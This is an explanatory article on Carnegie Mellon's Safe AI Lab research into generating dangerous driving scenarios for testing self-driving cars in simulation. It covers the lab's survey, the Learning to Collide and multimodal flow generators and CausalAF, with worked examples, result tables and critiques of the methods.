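# The CMU Safe AI Lab's research on generating safety-critical driving scenarios

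## Why dangerous scenarios have to be generated, and how the lab's survey classifies the methods

Safety-critical scenario generation uses computer models to create traffic situations in which a self-driving car is likely to crash or nearly crash. Because these situations are rare on real roads, engineers run them in a simulator, a program that imitates roads, vehicles, pedestrians and often the car's sensors, to see how the driving software responds. A research group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, led by Ding Zhao, built several scenario-generation models between 2020 and 2022 and wrote a much-cited survey of the field.

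*A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with the example of a child who runs into the lane after a ball. The car has very little time to react, and a small mistake can do great harm. Such moments are so rare in ordinary driving that a car can cover long distances without meeting one. In California's 2020 figures, cars from at least five companies drove more than 10,000 miles without a human taking over, but mostly in normal traffic.

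An accident much like the one in the example happened on January 23, 2026. A driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the accident in the *ODI Resume* (2026) that opened its investigation. Waymo reported minor injuries and said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

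It would take a company too long to see enough of these events through driving alone. In *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They estimated that this would take the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

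Fleets have grown since, and by the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over that distance than its benchmark for human drivers. An independent study, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for humans. Mileage can support a claim about one company's average crash rate, at least on the pre-mapped urban roads where its cars drive, a limit that Quartz (2026) mentions, but only after the cars are on the road. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, an engineer would have to watch about 780,000 miles of driving to see one crash, and far more to see another child run out from behind an SUV. To learn how new software will handle that situation before it is released, engineers have to stage it.

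### The lab

Zhao, an associate professor of mechanical engineering, directs the CMU Safe AI Lab. Zhao also held the National Science Foundation award that supported the survey, and its abstract describes the scarcity of failures as the main obstacle to evaluation. Wenhao Ding, lead author of the survey and the generator papers, finished his PhD at Carnegie Mellon in 2024 and is now a research scientist at NVIDIA, according to his NVIDIA staff page. The main papers are Learning to Collide (2020), which puts a cyclist in the car's path; a multimodal generator (2021), which looks for several distinct kinds of collision; CausalAF (2022), which uses a diagram of causes to build scenarios; and SafeBench (2022), a shared benchmark. The survey appeared as a preprint in February 2022 and in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in July 2023.

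### What a generator is trained to do

The simulated car under test is called the ego vehicle. Ding and colleagues define a scenario x as a combination of three sets: the static environment S (road shape, signs, traffic lights), the initial condition and properties I of the moving objects, and their behaviour B over time. In the example of the child, S is the street, I includes the child's starting position and speed, and B is the run into the lane. The driving system F has a perception module that locates nearby objects, a planning module that picks a path, and a control module that steers and brakes to follow it.

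The form a scenario takes depends on which module is being tested. Perception tests need camera images or laser-scanner point clouds, while planning tests can use much less data, such as the path of each road user. Testers may fix that path in advance, which makes the scenario easy to control. For more flexibility, they may instead give the road user a policy, which is a rule for choosing its next move based on what is happening around it.

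A generator is a model that outputs scenarios. Formally it is a probability distribution pθ(x) over scenarios, whose shape depends on adjustable parameters θ. Ding and colleagues state the aim as

θ̂ = arg max E[ g(F, x) ], with x drawn from pθ(x).

The objective is to find the generator parameters that produce scenarios with the highest average risk g when the driving system F is driving. Suppose g is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If 20 of 100 generated scenarios end in a crash, the average is 0.2, which is also the collision rate, and training should increase it. The preprint of *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) wrote the risk as f(x), without the driving system. The later form, which includes F, is better because a cautious car may stop for a pedestrian whom a faster car would hit.

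The formula is hard to solve because F is usually a black box. The tester can feed it a scenario and see what the car does, but cannot inspect F to find which small change to the scenario would have caused a crash. Each attempt takes one simulator run, called a query.

Recording only whether a crash happened also doesn't show how close a scenario came to one, so researchers often use a graded measure of risk. The best known is time-to-collision, which is the distance from the front of one car to the back of the car ahead in the same lane, divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. If the gap is 30 m, the follower drives at 20 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s, the time-to-collision is 3 seconds. The measure is undefined when the follower is slower than the leader, and this version doesn't cover other kinds of encounter, such as a child who comes from the side.

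Other measures use the distance left for stopping or the braking needed to avoid the crash. In the same example, the follower has to brake at about 1.7 m/s², which is gentle, but with a gap of 10 m it would have to brake at 5 m/s². *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a newer definition, under which a scenario is safety-critical if the ego vehicle causes or nearly causes a collision, or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one.

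The objective doesn't reward realism or variety, so a generator could score perfectly by producing one impossible crash over and over. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that measuring risk alone is not enough, and much of their survey covers what else a method needs.

### Three sources of information

The survey sorts methods by where the generator gets its information: recorded traffic, the tested car's failures, or human knowledge.

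Data-driven generation relies on recordings alone. In the simplest version, engineers replay a log, so that simulated vehicles follow the paths real vehicles took. Others fit a statistical model to the recordings, choosing θ to make the recorded scenarios as probable as possible (by maximising the sum of log pθ(x)), and then draw new scenarios from the model. The results resemble real traffic, but the method takes no account of the risk g or the driving system F, so a faithful model of ordinary traffic will produce danger about as often as ordinary traffic does. In *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy*, a short statement of his research, Ding (2023) says a drawback of his own first approach was that he could not tell how critical its scenarios were. In 2020 he addressed this with a model trained on both ordinary and collision data, which lets a user move step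 by step from ordinary scenarios towards collisions.

Adversarial generation includes the tested car in the generation process. In the survey's example, the generator tries to steer a simulated pedestrian into the car. The car avoids most of these collisions, and the tester is looking for the scenarios in which it doesn't. The generator minimises the expected value of Q(x, π), a score for how well the car's driving policy π performs in scenario x. Some methods, such as Learning to Collide, set only the starting conditions, which leaves few numbers to search over. Others control a road user at every time step, usually by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), which allows many more kinds of attack but makes the search harder.

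This approach finds failures much faster than replay because it is designed to find them. But it tends to produce a narrow set of scenarios, some of which break basic traffic rules. Ding writes that the scenarios from his own work, Learning to Collide, "usually lack diversity and reality due to the naive objective".

In knowledge-based generation, people supply rules or causes. An expert can write the scenario by hand, or a program can maximize the risk of an existing scenario subject to a constraint C(x) ≥ 0, which might require that vehicles not overlap. Several groups have moved the surrounding vehicles to shrink the area the ego vehicle can still drive into. CausalAF belongs in this class because it takes a causal diagram as given. Such knowledge keeps scenarios consistent with physical laws and traffic rules and can shorten the search. However, somebody has to provide it in a form that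 a neural network can use, and scenarios designed by hand are slow to make and limited by the expert's experience.

The classes overlap. Ding's multimodal generator is adversarial, but it also learns from recorded traffic what is plausible. The survey's formula for knowledge-based learning still contains g(F, x), so a method in that class can also learn from the tested car's failures. The classes are most useful as a list of techniques that can be combined, which is how Ding and colleagues use them when they give advice.

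### Five challenges, and which classes to combine

Fidelity is how likely a scenario is to occur in real traffic. Testing a car on difficult scenarios that could never occur has no value. One way to improve fidelity is to penalise the generator when its scenarios differ from recorded traffic, using a measure of the distance between two probability distributions such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This penalty makes it harder to generate dangerous scenarios, and according to the survey, most existing methods could not produce scenarios that were both realistic and safety-critical.

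Efficiency is how many dangerous scenarios a method finds for its effort, and the main obstacle is that the driving system is a black box. Researchers can train a transparent model to imitate the system and attack that model, or query the real system repeatedly to estimate which changes to a scenario raise the risk. They can also use importance sampling, which draws dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, but according to the survey, this is hard to extend to scenarios with many variables.

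Diversity means finding many different dangerous scenarios. Most generators at the time searched for the single best one. Developers who test on near-copies of one crash may end up with a car that has learned to avoid only that crash.

A scenario has transferability if it is also dangerous for a driving system other than the one used to find it. Ding and colleagues imagine an attacking vehicle trained to hit one particular car, step by step. If a different car takes another route, the attacker will probably miss, because it was not trained on that route. They suggest teaching the attacker a more general plan, such as appearing suddenly from behind another vehicle, and leaving the details of steering to a lower level of the model. The idea is plausible because few cars can easily cope with a late surprise, whatever their software. Ding and colleagues offer it as a direction for research and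 report no test of it.

Controllability is the ability to specify a scenario, such as by repeating one with some values fixed or by asking for a highway on which vehicles approach from different directions. The neural generators in the survey often failed when a user asked for conditions outside their training data.

No single class meets all five demands, so the survey recommends combining them in pairs. For a team that wants to search broadly for weaknesses, it suggests data-driven and adversarial methods. The team would train a model that covers many kinds of traffic, sample from it, and search near the samples for failures. Data-driven and knowledge-based methods suit a team with a specific requirement that it can write as a constraint. The team would alter recorded trajectories until they meet the constraint, though the results will cluster around one kind of event. Adversarial and knowledge-based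 methods suit a team that already has rules for a dangerous situation and wants more variety, since the search can fill in the speeds and distances.

This guidance is sensible, but it comes from reading the literature, and Ding and colleagues ran no experiment that compares the pairs. They also warn against simply training a car on whatever the generator finds, because adversarial scenarios tend to be worst cases and a car trained on them may become robust but too cautious.

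### Reception and newer surveys

By August 2026 the Scopus database listed 252 citations of the survey by Ding and colleagues. Papers on generating scenarios with language models, such as *Chat2Scenic* (2026), still cite it. In a comparison table in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, Song, Hu and colleagues rate it as covering critical scenarios fully, benchmarks and safety evidence partially, and closed-loop control (how a car should handle danger as it unfolds) not at all. They give their own survey full marks in every column, but the gap they identify is real, since Ding and colleagues focused on generating tests and said little about how a car should pass them.

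The closest successor to Ding's survey is *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025). Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks. Gao and colleagues count 93 papers on generating scenarios with them, nearly all too late for Ding's survey. They describe the three older classes of methods, then sort the new work by type of model: language models, models that combine language with images or other inputs, diffusion models (which turn random noise into a sample by removing the noise in steps) and world models (which predict how a scene will develop).

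The newer survey's largest addition is language. In ChatScene, one of the systems it reviews, GPT-4 turns a written description of a dangerous situation into a script for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A user can ask for a scenario in a sentence, which partly provides the controllability that Ding and colleagues found lacking. The newer survey also covers generated camera images and video in far more depth, and records how much of the scene a user can control with each diffusion-based generator.

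Sorting by model type, however, does not show whether a generator learns from the tested car's failures, which was the point of the older scheme. The older classes still fit the new systems. DiffScene, another system in the review, steers a diffusion model with three goals: raise the risk of collision, keep the ego vehicle from completing its task, and obey rules of realism. It therefore combines adversarial and knowledge-based generation with a learned model of traffic. Gao and colleagues add that developers of such steered models still have to tune the weight of each goal by hand. Song and colleagues list physical consistency, hard safety constraints and a way to measure how much of the range of dangers a set of scenarios covers as open problems for foundation models, so fidelity and diversity remain unsolved with the newer tools as well.

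## Searching for dangerous starting conditions: Learning to Collide and the multimodal generator

Two of the lab's adversarial generators set only a cyclist's starting conditions. They search over just four numbers, which makes them good examples of how such a search works and where it goes wrong.

### Learning to Collide

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*, trained a neural network to put a cyclist where a simulated car would hit them. They presented the work at IROS, a large robotics conference. The network's input, S, is the ego vehicle's route and target speed (the later survey uses the same letter for the static environment). Given S, the network draws the cyclist's position X and Y, then a heading φ, then a trigger distance D. The cyclist waits until the ego vehicle comes within D and then sets off. The probability of a whole scenario is the product of the separate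 draws:

P(X, Y, φ, D | S) = P(X | S) · P(Y | S) · P(φ | S, X, Y) · P(D | S, X, Y, φ)

The heading has to depend on the position because a heading that takes a cyclist into the car's path from one side of the road would take them away from it on the other. X and Y, however, depend only on S, so for a given route and speed the network cannot represent a link between the two coordinates, such as dangerous positions that lie along a diagonal.

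The network outputs small numbers, which the program rescales to the simulator's units. For example, a hypothetical draw of 0.12, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.10 places the cyclist at X = 12 and Y = −4.5, facing 90 degrees. The cyclist sets off when the car is 20 + 4 = 24 metres away.

The simulator then runs the scenario and the program computes a reward. The reward is minus the distance between cyclist and car, plus 10 if they collide, minus 20 if the cyclist started too near the route. A collision at a distance of 1.5 metres gives −1.5 + 10 = 8.5. (The distance in a crash can be above zero, presumably because it is measured between their centres.) A miss by 3 metres gives −3 and a closer miss gives more, so the generator gets some guidance even before it has caused a crash. The penalty of 20 rules out the trivial solution of placing the cyclist right in front of the car, because the same crash would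 then give −11.5, less than a miss by 11 metres.

### Learning from the reward alone

REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992, gets around the black-box driving system. It needs only the reward R and the probability that the generator itself gave to its draw x:

θ ← θ + η · R · ∇θ log pθ(x | S)

Changing the parameters θ in the direction of the gradient ∇θ log pθ makes the same draw more probable. The reward and the constant step size η determine how far the parameters move, and a negative reward reverses the direction.

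In *Learning to Collide*, each value comes from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gradient with respect to the mean is (x − μ)/σ². Suppose the curve for X has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.1, and the draw is 0.12, as above. The gradient is 0.02/0.01 = 2. With η = 0.001 and a reward of 8.5, the mean rises by 0.017 to 0.117, closer to the draw that caused the crash. If the cyclist had missed by 5 metres, the reward of −5 would have pushed the mean down to 0.09. Over many runs the curve drifts towards values that cause collisions. (In the real generator the mean comes from a network, so the update changes the network's weights.)

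The algorithm printed in *Learning to Collide* subtracts the gradient. With this reward, subtraction would train the generator to avoid crashes, so the minus sign is almost certainly a mistake.

### The test, and the flaw

Ding and colleagues tested the generator in CARLA, with an ego vehicle that simply follows a set path. They trained on 10 routes with target speeds of 20 to 50 km/h and compared the generator with four baselines, with 30 runs each. They published the results only as plots. The generator takes the route and speed as inputs, so it can be trained once and used on many routes, which is what "adaptive" means in the paper's subtitle.

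A car that only follows a path and does not brake for cyclists is easy to hit. The generator just has to find a starting point and a trigger distance that bring the cyclist and the car to the same spot at the same moment. Success at this is little evidence of how well the method would work against a car that tries to avoid the cyclist.

The authors themselves also found that the generator captures only one part of the dangerous region, because a Gaussian has a single peak. Suppose cyclists cause crashes when they start about 5 metres to the left or right of some point, but not in between. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both sides would put many of its samples in the gap, so a narrow one on either side gets a higher reward. REINFORCE settles on one side, and a developer who tests with the result learns nothing about cyclists who start on the other.

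### A generator with more than one peak

In *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) replaced the Gaussians with a normalizing flow to cover several clusters, or modes. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in April 2021. Each scenario is again four numbers, which give the cyclist's starting position and velocity. The cyclist then rides at constant speed.

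A normalizing flow draws random numbers from a simple distribution and passes them through an invertible function. In one dimension, draw u from a standard bell curve and let x = 2u + 3. To find the probability density at x = 5, run the function backwards to get u = 1, where the bell curve has density 0.242, and halve it, because the function has spread the same probability over twice the width. The answer is 0.121. The general formula, which Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, derive in their review of the subject, is

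p(x) = p_u(f(x)) · |det ∂f/∂x|

Here f is the function that maps x back to u, and the determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Neural network layers replace the straight line in the example, and enough of them can turn one hump into several. Ding and colleagues used a design called RealNVP and added the ego vehicle's route as an input, which makes it a conditional flow. Once trained, the flow can generate new scenarios and compute the density of any given scenario. The method uses these densities to judge plausibility and to steer the search.

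### The plausibility prior

Ordinary training of a flow makes every sample in the training set more probable, with equal force. Ding and colleagues instead gave each sample a weight:

w(x) = r(x) + β q(x)

The risk r is exp(−d), where d is the smallest distance between the cyclist and the car. It is 1 at zero distance, 0.37 at 1 metre and 0.05 at 3 metres. The other term, q, measures how plausible the scenario is, and β weights q. To compute q, Ding and colleagues trained another flow on recordings of real traffic from *The inD Dataset* (2019), which contains 10 hours of drone footage of more than 11,500 road users at four intersections in Germany.

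In the paper's figures, the generator trained without q reproduces every kind of dangerous scenario in its training samples, including cyclists riding against traffic, but the one trained with q produces no wrong-way cyclists.

Adding the two terms is questionable, though. Suppose βq ranges from 0 to 0.5. A wrong-way cyclist who causes a crash, with r = 0.9 and q = 0, gets a weight of 0.9. A law-abiding cyclist who passes 3 metres from the car gets 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. So an implausible crash can outweigh an ordinary ride, and the ordinary ride still gets a substantial weight even though little happens in it. A larger β reduces the share of implausible crashes but raises the share of harmless rides. Multiplying r by q would have given high weights only to scenarios that are both dangerous and plausible. Another limitation is that q reflects only how cyclists behave at four German intersections.

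### The adaptive sampler

The flow needs samples to train on. Uniform random draws are wasteful, since only about 9% of them lead to a collision in this task. A search that always moves towards higher risk has the opposite fault: it climbs the nearest peak and stays there. Ding and colleagues' sampler moves each scenario uphill on

c(x) = r(x) − γ p(x)

where p is the density that the flow currently assigns to the scenario and γ is a constant. Suppose one cluster of crashes has risk 0.9 and the flow already gives it a density of 2, while another has risk 0.8 and a density near 0. With γ = 0.3, c is 0.3 for the first cluster and 0.8 for the second, so the sampler goes where the flow has learned nothing yet. As the flow learns that cluster too, its value drops and the search moves on.

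The sampler estimates the slope by adding small random changes ε to the scenario, running each altered copy, and averaging:

∇c(x) ≈ average of ε · c(x + σε) / σ

Changes that raise c pull the scenario in their direction, at a cost of several queries per step.

Ding and colleagues compared this sampler with two others on a toy problem with four modes. One followed r alone and got stuck. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, estimated with a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives the uncertainty of its predictions at untried points). It could reach all four modes, but it also sampled unimportant points and collected unbalanced data. Only the sampler with feedback from the flow covered the four modes well.

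### What the weighted training produces

According to the paper, the log-likelihood of a generated scenario (the logarithm of its density) is proportional to its risk, although the mathematics gives a somewhat different result. If the paper's claim holds, a tester can use the log-likelihood as a danger score and ask for mild, moderate or severe scenarios.

Let π(x) be the density with which the sampler supplies training scenarios for a given route. Training maximises

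J(p) = ∫ π(x) w(x) log p(x) dx

Write Z for the integral of π(x)w(x), and define p\*(x) = π(x)w(x)/Z, which is a proper probability density. Then

J(p) = Z ∫ p\*(x) log p(x) dx = −Z · KL(p\* ‖ p) + a constant

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the constant does not depend on p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p\*. The best possible generator is therefore

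p(x) ∝ π(x) · w(x)

Papamakarios and colleagues use the same identity to show that ordinary maximum likelihood, where every weight is 1, fits a flow to the distribution the training samples came from.

If the sampler is uniform and β is zero, p is proportional to r, so the log-likelihood equals log r, or −d, plus a constant. It rises linearly as the cyclist gets closer to the car, so the paper's claim holds if "risk" means closeness. The claim does not hold for r itself, because raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.69 to the log-likelihood, the same amount as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

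The adaptive sampler also does not sample uniformly. If it samples one cluster three times as often as another, the density there is three times as high at the same risk. This adds 1.1 to the log-likelihood, as much as moving the cyclist 1.1 metres closer. Plausibility also raises the density without adding danger. Ding and colleagues do plot a roughly linear relationship between risk and log-likelihood for their generator. They compare it with an unweighted generator, trained only on dangerous samples, which concentrates on the highest risks. The plot supports the claim for that experiment, but the training method does not guarantee that it holds in others.

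Flows also have difficulty keeping modes separate. A flow turns a distribution with one peak into one with several by applying a continuous function, which leaves thin bridges of probability between the peaks. *Amortized Inference of Multi-Modal Posteriors using Likelihood-Weighted Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows this in a close relative of the lab's method, a RealNVP trained with weighted samples and a single Gaussian as its starting distribution. On a three-dimensional test problem, the flow found all three modes but left bridges between them. The proposed remedy is to start from a mixture of separate Gaussians. In the driving task, a bridge would consist of scenarios in between two kinds of crash, some of them harmless. The reported collision rate is 100%, so either few samples fell on bridges or the dangerous regions in so simple a task are connected anyway.

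### The comparison

The experiment took place at an intersection in CARLA, again with an ego vehicle that follows a set route. For each of 10 routes, Ding and colleagues drew 1,000 scenarios per method and counted the collisions.

| Method | Queries during training | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | none | 9% ± 1% |
| Human design | none | 35% ± 21% |
| REINFORCE, single Gaussian | about 1,000 | 97% ± 2% |
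| REINFORCE, mixture of Gaussians | about 1,000 | 98% ± 1% |
| Flow with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | about 1,000 | 100% |
| Flow with adaptive sampler | about 3,000 | 100% |
| Flow with uniform sampler | about 100,000 | 100% |
| Grid search | 100 million | 100% |

Grid search tries 100 values for each of the four numbers, so it needs 100⁴ = 100 million runs. The human-designed scenarios follow rules from the CARLA driving challenge that start the cyclist moving when the car reaches a certain place. These scenarios don't adapt to the route, and their collision rate varies widely between routes. The query counts are rough because the researchers judged by eye when each method had settled.

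The single-Gaussian row is the method of *Learning to Collide*. The flow with the adaptive sampler has a collision rate three percentage points higher but uses about three times as many queries, a gain that wouldn't justify the extra queries if only the collision rate mattered. With the same flow, adaptive sampling uses about 3,000 queries, compared with 100,000 for uniform sampling.

The mixture of Gaussians is the most informative row. One component took nearly all the weight, so the mixture didn't fix the flaw found in the earlier generator, even though it can represent several peaks. This happened because REINFORCE draws its samples from the current generator and keeps returning to the first high-reward cluster it finds. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampling method that follows gradients, also stayed in one mode, even though it supplied samples to a flow. The search therefore needs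 something to push it out of the modes it has already found, as well as a generator that can represent several modes.

The gain over REINFORCE is coverage of modes, which Ding and colleagues show in figures but do not measure. They had most of what they needed to measure it. At a collision rate of 9%, the uniform version's 100,000 queries should contain about 9,000 crashes, enough for a reference set to check how many kinds of crash each method reproduces. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports separate scores for failure rate, density and coverage. The failure rate is the same as the collision rate, the density score measures how well the generated failures match the most common real ones, and the coverage score measures how much of the full range of failures they span. A generator stuck on one mode could have a failure rate near 100% but a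 poor coverage score.

### Six drivers that learned by trial and error

Ding and colleagues also used the generator to compare driving systems, its intended purpose. They trained six reinforcement learning drivers to reach a goal at the intersection while staying on the road and avoiding the cyclist. Two, DQN and A2C, controlled only the car's acceleration along a fixed route. The other four (PPO, DDPG, SAC and a model-based driver, which predicts what will happen next before choosing an action) controlled throttle and steering, so the two groups are not directly comparable.

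When the researchers trained and tested the drivers on uniformly drawn cyclists, all six had similar rewards and collision rates. When they tested the same drivers on scenarios from the multimodal generator, the results differed widely. They then trained and tested all six on generated scenarios, where the model-based driver earned the highest reward and had the fewest collisions. SAC learned faster than DDPG and finished with a higher reward. A2C and PPO did poorly, and PPO was unstable. Ding and colleagues suggest that A2C and PPO suffer because they learn only from their latest experience, not from the varied dangers they met earlier.

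The contrast between the two tests is a good argument for generated scenarios. If most cyclists pose no threat, a test mostly measures driving without hazards, so a weak driver looks as good as a strong one. The ranking deserves less trust because it comes from one intersection with one cyclist, the paper reports it only in plots, and the authors warn that their conclusions may hold only in that environment.

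## Using a causal graph to build scenarios: CausalAF

In the two earlier generators, a single cyclist crosses the path of a car that does not brake. But many real accidents depend on a third object, like the double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. *CausalAF* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that builds such scenes from a diagram of what causes the danger. The team presented the final version at the Conference on Robot Learning in December 2022.

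Ding and colleagues give the example of a parked car that hides a pedestrian from the ego vehicle. They point out on their conference poster that the scene is not safety-critical without the parked car, because the ego vehicle can then see the pedestrian. A generator that learns only from crashes has to find out by trial and error that the parked car matters and that other vehicles do not. Experts give CausalAF this information before training starts.

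### Two kinds of graph

The experts' diagram is a causal graph. Its nodes are objects, and an arrow from one object to another means that the first influences the second. The graph contains no positions or speeds, so one graph describes many scenes.

A behavioral graph describes one scenario. Each node has a type, such as ego vehicle, other vehicle, static object or pedestrian. The edges give the simulator an object's starting position and velocity relative to another object, its acceleration and its size. An edge can also make one object move towards another. An object that moves independently has an edge to itself.

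CausalAF takes the causal graph as input and outputs behavioral graphs. Like the multimodal generator, it uses a normalizing flow. Its flow is autoregressive, so it generates a scenario piece by piece, and each piece can depend on the earlier ones.

CausalAF's name is easy to confuse with that of a different method. *Causal Autoregressive Flows* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2021) also uses the fact that an autoregressive flow handles its variables in a fixed order, much as causes come before effects. It does so to discover causal relations in data, which CausalAF does not do, and to predict what would happen if a variable were different.

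### Building the parked-car scene

Suppose the causal graph has an arrow from the ego vehicle A to the pedestrian P and another from the parked car B to P. A further vehicle U is also in the street and has no arrows at all. (This graph and the numbers below are hypothetical.)

CausalAF starts with an empty behavioral graph and adds one object at a time. The causal order mask rules out any object whose causes are not yet in the scene. A and B are both causes of P, so the flow can start with A, B or U but not with P. If it adds A, then U, then B, it can add P next.

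The flow next generates P's edges, which set where P starts and how it moves. The causal visibility mask blanks out the data on every object that is not a cause of P, so the flow computes P's position from A and B alone, and U has no effect on it.

Suppose A drives at 10 m/s, and P starts 30 metres ahead and 4.5 metres to the side of A's path, walking towards that path at 1.5 m/s. Both reach the same spot after 3 seconds. If B hides P until half a second before that, A is 5 metres from the spot when P comes into view. Braking at 5 m/s², A needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits P. Without B, A could see P from 30 metres away and would stop in time.

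In symbols, the probability of a behavioral graph Gᴮ given the causal graph Gᶜ is

p(Gᴮ | Gᶜ) = ∏ p(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)

where Xⱼ is object j with its edges, and PAⱼ is the set of its causes (its "parents" in the graph). In the example this is p(A) · p(B) · p(U) · p(P | A, B). The order mask makes sure that the parents exist when the flow needs them, and the visibility mask makes sure that it uses nothing else. In *Learning to Collide*, the researchers wrote the dependences between the cyclist's four numbers into the network by hand. In CausalAF they can change the dependences by drawing another graph.

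The simulator then runs the scenario and returns a reward of 1 if the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another object falls below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE uses this reward to update the flow, so a run without a crash doesn't change it, and a near miss gets the same reward as an empty street. This makes the search harder than in *Learning to Collide*, where the reward rose as the cyclist came closer. For example, if one random draw in ten includes a suitable parked car and one in ten includes a suitable pedestrian, only one in a hundred includes both, and a batch of 128 scenarios contains about one useful example.

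The appendix lists 500 rounds of training with batches of 128. If each scenario in a batch takes one query, training takes 64,000 queries, about 20 times as many as the multimodal generator used for its single cyclist. The paper calls CausalAF efficient relative to the same model without a causal graph.

### How often the scenarios end in a crash

Ding and colleagues tested CausalAF in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The ego vehicle drives at a constant speed until its sensors detect an obstacle ahead, then slows down. This makes collisions harder to cause than with the cars in the cyclist experiments, and it means the generator can benefit from using a parked car to block the sensors' view.

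The first of three settings is an intersection where a traffic light changes to give the ego vehicle the right of way. The second is a crossing where a pedestrian walks across the ego vehicle's route. The third is a highway where the ego vehicle changes lanes to pass a parked car while another vehicle approaches in the opposite lane. The collision rates were as follows.

| Generator | Intersection | Pedestrian crossing | Highway |
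|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal generator | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Learning to Collide | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| CausalAF, order mask only | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| CausalAF, both masks | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

CausalAF has the highest rate in every setting, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the visibility mask. With the order mask alone, it does slightly better than Learning to Collide at the intersection and on the highway, and worse at the crossing. Adding the visibility mask raises the rate by 29 percentage points at the intersection and 26 at the crossing, but by only 3 on the highway, which is within the reported spread.

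The two older generators had collision rates of 97% to 100% in the cyclist experiment but do much worse here, probably because this ego vehicle brakes and because the researchers designed both generators for a single cyclist, not for scenes with several objects. Their order has also changed, and the multimodal generator now comes last, though collision rates don't measure the variety or realism of its scenarios.

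Ding and colleagues also added between 1 and 16 irrelevant vehicles to the pedestrian setting, then trained CausalAF and a version without masks. CausalAF's advantage grew with the number of irrelevant vehicles. This fits the large effect of the visibility mask, since a network without it has to learn to ignore each extra vehicle from only a few crashes. But the researchers knew which vehicles were irrelevant because they had put them there. On a real street, someone would have to judge which vehicles play no part in the danger, and could be wrong.

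A causal graph might also make the scenarios more alike, since it restricts what the generator can do. To check this, Ding and colleagues compared the variance of the objects' positions and velocities with and without the graph and found very little difference. But variance is a weak measure of diversity. Pedestrians who start either 5 metres to the left or 5 metres to the right of some point have a variance of 25, and so do pedestrians spread evenly within about 8.7 metres of it. The comparison can rule out a generator that produces nearly the same scenario every time, but it can't show how many distinct clusters the scenarios form or whether the experts left a kind of accident out of the graph.

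### Training drivers on the scenarios

Ding and colleagues then used the scenarios to train four reinforcement learning drivers: SAC, PPO, DDPG and a model-based driver. Retraining cut SAC's collision rate on CausalAF's intersection scenarios from 0.91 to 0.08. The rate also fell on scenarios from the other generators, which is better evidence, because a driver that had only memorised patterns in CausalAF's scenarios would have improved little there. A low collision rate alone doesn't show that a car drives well, because a car that stops at every parked vehicle would also have few crashes. The lab's survey warns about this kind of excessive caution.

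Before retraining, the model-based driver crashed in 97% to 98% of cases. This is surprising because it had the fewest collisions of six drivers in the cyclist experiments.

Training may be part of the explanation. The model-based driver did well with cyclists after training on generated scenarios, so the fair comparison is with its results here after retraining. The scenes also differ. A driver that plans by predicting what comes next has an advantage with a visible cyclist riding at constant speed, but much less of one with a pedestrian it cannot see.

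A 2022 draft of the paper may offer a simpler explanation. It gives the same figures, 0.91 for SAC at the intersection and 0.97 to 0.98 for the model-based driver, but as the results of drivers trained on generated scenarios. Ding and colleagues cite them there as proof that such drivers do better, so a high number must be good rather than bad. Drivers trained on random scenarios score only 0.35 (SAC) and 0.62 (model-based) at the intersection. On this reading, the model-based driver is the best of the four and PPO the worst, which agrees with the cyclist experiments, whereas reading the figures as collision rates before retraining makes the model-based driver the worst.

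This many identical figures are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. The main finding holds either way. If 0.91 is the share of runs without a crash, SAC's collision rate after training is 0.09, almost the same as the 0.08 in the final version. But the ranking of the drivers depends on which description is right, so it isn't reliable.

### Does a truer graph mean more crashes?

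The paper also contains a theorem. Let G\* be the true causal graph, and let G₁ and G₂ be two wrong ones. G₁ is closer to the truth, which means that fewer of its arrows differ from those of G\*, and G₂ is G₁ with one arrow added. After training, the theorem states,

P(crash | G₂) < P(crash | G₁) < P(crash | G\*)

If a more accurate graph always produced more crashes, a team could judge its graph by the collision rate.

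The proof splits the probability of a crash into one factor for each object and compares the factors. It assumes that every object gets a higher probability with its true causes as input than with any other set, and that, of two wrong sets of causes, the one closer to the truth gives the higher probability. Multiplying the factors then gives the theorem, so the assumptions are nearly the theorem itself, stated for one object at a time.

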